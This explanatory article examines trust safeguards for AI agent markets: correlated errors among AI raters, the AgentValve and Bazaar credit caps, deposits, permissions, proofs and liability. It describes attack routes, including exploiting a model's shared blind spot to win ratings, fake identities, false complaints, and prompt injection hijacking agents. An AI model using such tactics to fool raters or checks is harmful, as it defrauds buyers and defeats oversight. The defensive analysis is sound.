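A buyer would gain more from accurate raters than from varied ones. If two raters each accepted 20% of bad work and their errors were independent, both would miss 4% of it. With a correlation of 0.36, which the study found for pairs of models from the same family, both would miss 9.8%. With the 0.26 it found for pairs from different families, both would miss 8.2%. Halving each rater's error rate to 10% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce the share both miss to 4.2%. The study read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. In its results, mixing families lowered the rate of shared mistakes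 from 9.8% to 8.9% by one method and raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% by another.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to catch some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. They gave each model two opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses mistakes by models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

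By the same arithmetic, correlated errors weaken any trust score that combines separate chains. In the earlier example, agent A had two chains to provider C, each worth 0.72, and its trust rose to 0.92 if they were independent. If the intermediaries' errors have a correlation of 0.39, the chance that both mislead A is 0.28² + 0.39 × 0.28 × 0.72, or about 0.16, so A's trust should rise only to 0.84. If both intermediaries run on the same model and always make the same mistakes, A's trust should stay at 0.72.

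A dishonest provider could exploit this without fake identities or accomplices. If it found a fault that a popular model fails to detect, such as plausible but wrong invoice totals, every honest buyer using that model might give the provider top marks. Checks for shared owners or funding would find nothing, because the buyers would be separate customers.

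## AgentValve: limiting the loss when a trust score is wrong

If the model that buyers use cannot detect a provider's mistakes, honest buyers will give that provider top marks, and a scoring formula cannot correct for that. Jia Tan's record looked just as good. Some designers have therefore stopped trying to work out who is honest and instead limit how much dishonest participants can take. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, October 2026) describes a payment system that does this for AI agents, adapting an older design for marketplaces such as eBay.

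### Bazaar: credit that each purchase ties up

*Bazaar* (Post, Shah and Mislove, 2011) cites an eBay user who opened 260 accounts, invented praise for them and stole more than $717,000 from over 5,000 people. eBay's score gave full weight to easily earned or invented praise. It also left out sales still in progress, so a cheat could collect many payments before the first complaint arrived.

Bazaar links two users when a sale between them goes well. The link's capacity is the total value of their successful sales. Before a buyer pays a stranger, the marketplace checks whether the maximum flow between them covers the price. If it doesn't, the marketplace flags the sale, and can then block it or require a third party to hold the money.

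If the flow is sufficient, Bazaar puts capacity equal to the purchase price on hold. In the paper's example, a $10 purchase holds $2 of capacity through one intermediary and $8 through another. Positive feedback from the buyer restores the capacity and adds a direct $10 link between buyer and seller. Neutral feedback, or none by the deadline, only restores the capacity, and negative feedback permanently removes it. Since capacity on hold cannot support another sale, cheats can steal no more in total than the value of their successful sales to honest users, however many accounts they open.

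Newcomers have no links, so they must either borrow links from friends, who put their own capacity at risk, or deposit money with the marketplace as security.

The researchers tested Bazaar on 8.9 million ratings involving 3.2 million users, covering 90 days and five categories of eBay's British site. They built the links from 80% of the ratings and simulated the remaining sales. Depending on the category, Bazaar wrongly flagged between 1.1% and 4.7% of the sales that buyers had praised. But the simulation excluded users with fewer than five transactions, and Bazaar would flag newcomers most often.

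Post and colleagues also estimated that Bazaar would have flagged £164,791 worth of sales that ended in complaints, or 36% of the total. For each seller, they counted the amount by which the value of sales with complaints exceeded the value of praised sales, rather than running a simulation. Good sales from before the 90 days would have given some sellers more credit, so the real figure could be lower. Some of the complaints were also probably not about fraud.

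### How an AgentValve payment works

Bazaar needs an operator that sees every sale. AgentValve replaces the operator with a smart contract on Ethereum, and its links run in one direction, from the agent that trusts to the agent it trusts. A payment goes through four stages:

1. **Trust roots.** At the start, the system gives a few trust roots, which it assumes are honest, links of fixed capacity to chosen agents. A new provider can get capacity from a root by paying a non-refundable fee of the same amount, as long as the root's budget allows it. A new buyer can make its first payment through a root's link.
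2. **Route search.** A program called a pathfinder looks for chains with enough capacity between buyer and provider. Anyone can run one. Buyers needn't trust it, because the contract checks every route.
3. **Reservation and payment.** In a single step, the contract reserves capacity on every link in the route and sends the money to the provider.
4. **Feedback.** The buyer's rating releases the reserved capacity or destroys it.

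Suppose agent A pays provider C $2 for the invoice job. A has no link to C, but it has a $10 link to B, and B has a $6 link to C. The table shows the capacity available for new payments.

| | A to B | B to C | A to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | $10 | $6 | none |
| While A checks the work | $8 | $4 | none |
| After praise | $10 | $6 | $2 |
| After a neutral rating, or none by the deadline | $10 | $6 | none |
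| After a complaint | $8 | $4 | none |

C receives the $2 immediately, and a complaint does not get it back. The complaint only reduces what C can take from later buyers through the same links. B loses no money for trusting C, but A can now send less through B.

### Limits on fake providers and false complaints

In the paper's example, two links with a capacity of 10 each lead from honest agents to an attacker's group. The attacker can add any number of fake identities and let them trust one another at 1,000, but honest agents can never have more than 20 at risk at once. This prevents the parallel attack that works against ordinary maximum-flow scores, because payments to the fakes all draw on the same 20, and the contract rejects any payment that would take the total above it.

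Reservations create a different opportunity for attackers, who can pose as buyers and destroy honest agents' capacity with false complaints. The paper proves a limit on this damage:

honest capacity destroyed ≤ (maximum path length − 1) × amount the attacker has paid honest providers

An attacker can send payments through honest agents only over its own links to them, and it gets such a link only by paying an honest provider and praising the work. Suppose it pays $10 and a path can have at most six links. It can then route $10 over that link and through several honest agents to a fake provider it controls, and complain. The formula limits the damage to $50, but the actual maximum here is $40, because the first link belongs to the attacker and the last leads back to it, leaving four between honest agents.

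The attack may also cost less than the $10, because the attacker received a service for the money. The provider might even refund it, and the link would remain. The paper therefore makes no claim about the attacker's net cost.

Destroying capacity can cut honest agents off from one another, even though it steals no money. In a network built from Ethereum payments, removing the most important link broke 12% of the connections between pairs of agents, and removing the top five broke 30%. Removing five at random broke less than 1%. The test assumed that an attacker could reach the links it wanted to destroy. An attacker can also block honest payments without complaining, by repeatedly reserving capacity and getting it back at the deadline.

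### What the tests measured

The researchers built the Ethereum network from payments made between 29 January and 2 August 2026 among wallets that owned registered agents. Filtering left 12,527 payments among 1,055 owners, with a median link capacity of about $12. The researchers treated every payment as if the buyer had been satisfied, but the data don't show whether buyers were satisfied or even whether the payments were for agents' work.

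The experiment added as many as 10,000 fake identities to this network and to artificial ones. The amount at risk stayed at the cap, while under two simple global scores it grew in proportion to the number of fakes. The proof already guaranteed this result, so the experiment mainly confirms that the program works as designed.

The more informative test was whether honest payments got through. Fewer than 2% of the possible buyer-provider pairs in the Ethereum network had any chain between them. The researchers tried 100 payments of up to about $12 between connected pairs, allowing up to eight chains per payment and ten links per chain. Only 50 succeeded. Another 44 failed because no combination of chains had enough capacity, and the other six failed because of the limits on chains. AgentValve would currently refuse nearly all payments between strangers in this network. With the same limits,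 every payment succeeded in an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each, but nobody knows whether a real market will become that dense.

For what the researchers call a common payment, where the buyer already has a direct link to the provider, approval cost between $0.04 and $0.21 in Ethereum fees. Buyers had such a link for 87% of the payments in the data. Approving a payment through a single chain of eight links would cost about $0.11 to $0.56. The agent payments that Ramji and colleagues recorded averaged nine cents, so the fee could exceed the payment. Cheaper blockchains would help, since rating an agent on Base costs about a twentieth of what it costs on Ethereum.

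### What the cap leaves open

The guarantee depends on honest trust roots. A dishonest root could enlarge its links to its own fake providers without limit by paying and praising them. New buyers can make their first payment through a root without a link to it, so nothing would cap their combined losses.

Even with honest roots, the cap limits losses at any one moment but not over time. Suppose C does $10 of good work for each of fifty honest buyers. Their praise gives C $500 of capacity, so it can steal $500 in one night. This doubles its income, and it can start again under a new name. Capacity could also cost C less than it appears to, because C could refund part of its customers' payments as a loyalty bonus and would keep all the capacity those payments had created.

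Buyers also have to notice bad work. If they don't notice a fault before the deadline, the contract restores the provider's capacity and the provider can cheat them again. If they praise the faulty work, the provider gains capacity. Buyers that share a model could all make this mistake, and the provider's capacity would rise with each sale. A longer deadline gives buyers more time to notice faults, but it also ties up honest providers' capacity for longer.

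The cap also counts only the price of a job. An agent that charges $2 to sort someone's email could leak passwords worth far more. The xz backdoor was in free software, so a limit on payments would not have stopped it.

### Combining safeguards

Other safeguards cover some of these gaps. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares six grounds on which one agent might trust another: its own claims, credentials from third parties, cryptographic proof, a deposit, its reputation, and technical limits on what it can do. It finds that existing protocols combine these differently. A2A relies mainly on agents' claims about themselves and on restrictions that each company sets. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google, PayPal and others introduced in 2025, adds a signed authorisation from the user. The signature shows that the user approved a purchase, but not that the agent chose well.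 ERC-8004 combines reputation with optional checks.

They conclude that no single ground for trust is enough. They argue that reputation should help rank candidates and decide how often to check them, but that a high score should never exempt an agent from the basic safeguards. The comparison is a reasoned argument with no experiments.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind reach a similar position in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They propose several layers of protection for markets of agents, reasoning that one layer will catch what another misses if they fail for different reasons. They acknowledge that many measures still need to be developed.

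### Deposits

Tomašev and colleagues propose requiring an agent to put down a deposit before it takes on high-stakes work. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit would go to the victim or an insurance pool. Unlike AgentValve, the deposit could compensate the buyer.

A deposit can also change how a good reputation affects an agent's incentives. In the model by Gatta and colleagues, suppose an agent can steal every dollar customers entrust to it, earns five cents per dollar in each period if honest, and values the next period's income at 90% of today's. Each dollar of business is then worth 0.05 / (1 − 0.9) = $0.50 to the agent if it stays honest and $1 if it steals. A better reputation brings in more dollars and so makes theft more tempting.

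Adding a deposit of 60 cents per dollar reduces the gain from theft to $0.40. If tying up the deposit costs the agent 1% per period, honesty is still worth $0.44, so a better reputation now favours honesty. If it costs 4%, honesty is worth only $0.26 and theft is again the better choice, though by less than without a deposit. These figures assume that reputations change slowly, and they leave out what the agent would earn or pay when starting again.

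Honest agents also bear the cost of the deposit, and Hu and Rong warn that large deposits favour wealthy participants. They also note that a deposit won't stop an attacker who is willing to lose it to cause damage. The deposit has to grow with the amount of business it covers, since $100 behind fifty simultaneous jobs is only $2 per job.

Above all, somebody has to detect the misconduct. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of agents, estimates how often different checks would catch an answer that has the right format but the wrong meaning. Comparing digital fingerprints of the output would almost never catch it. Having several agents repeat the job would catch it 33–67% of the time, and human review 70–90%. If a cheat could gain $500, the deposit would have to exceed about $1,500 with a 33% chance of detection, or about $560 with a 90% chance.

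### Restricted permissions and proof of work

Permissions limit harm even when no one knows which agents are honest. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent register a role, such as data analyst, that determines which services and databases it can use. A could let C read the scanned invoices but not the mailbox they came from. Such limits protect things that AgentValve cannot price, and they work even if someone hijacks an honest agent with a prompt injection.

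Tight limits also make agents less useful, and software meant to confine an agent can have flaws. Permissions don't prevent bad work within the permitted task either. C needs to see the invoices to do the job, and it can still get the totals wrong.

Proof can catch some of those errors. A secure chip can certify which program ran, and a cryptographic proof can establish that a calculation followed its rules, so A doesn't need to know C's history. If a contract holds the payment until the proof arrives, A also avoids paying for work that fails the check. But proofs can take a lot of computation, and they work only if someone can state precisely what counts as correct. Hu and Rong add that an agent can prove it followed its instructions even when those instructions were harmful.

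When no formula can check the work, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an AI judge decide whether the contract should pay. This judge would have the same risks of manipulation and shared errors as other AI raters.

### A person or company that answers for the agent

Tomašev and colleagues would admit an agent to a market only if its cryptographic identity were tied to the verified legal identity of its owner, even if another agent created it. This would make whitewashing much harder and let victims recover losses above any deposit or cap.

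Courts have begun to hold companies responsible for their software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The same year, a US court allowed a claim that Workday, which supplies AI screening software, had acted as an employer's agent.

Responsibility is harder to assign in long chains of agents. If C hands the invoices to a subcontractor that uses another company's model and a third company's tools, any of them may have caused the error. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that no legal regime yet divides responsibility among the parties to such a chain. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing its proposed AI Liability Directive. Suing over a $2 job would also cost far more than the loss, so small thefts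 would probably go unpunished unless a regulator pursued them or a large group of victims acted together.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) objects that owners who bear full liability will control their agents tightly and so limit what the agents can do. For a buyer, tight control may be an advantage. The paper recommends starting with owners' liability and gradually moving to insurance and deposits. Insurance could help even when the owner has no money, and Tomašev and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for risky agents or refuse to cover them. Insurers would need reliable records of what agents have done to set those prices.

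*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that holding humans liable will not be enough if agents pursue goals in ways their owners cannot predict, and that the law should also be able to hold agents themselves accountable. This argument depends on agents having such goals and responding to penalties. If an agent does not respond, the penalty has to fall on somebody who can change the agent or switch it off.

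### Matching the safeguards to the job

No buyer would pay for all of this on every job, so Hu and Rong sort tasks into four levels of risk. Searching public information needs little more than an agent's description of itself. For a small, reversible payment, such as A's $2, they suggest a signed request, narrow permissions, a small refundable deposit and a minimum reputation. For high-stakes work, they would require proof or several independent checks, and a deposit or insurance large enough to cover the worst likely loss. The most critical tasks would also need human approval and limits that nobody can override.

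Somebody still has to set the level, and price is a poor guide when a cheap job gives access to valuable data. A cheat could also split one large payment into many small ones, each below the threshold. The buyer would have to add up its payments to the same provider, and to any other identities with the same owner, before deciding which level applied.
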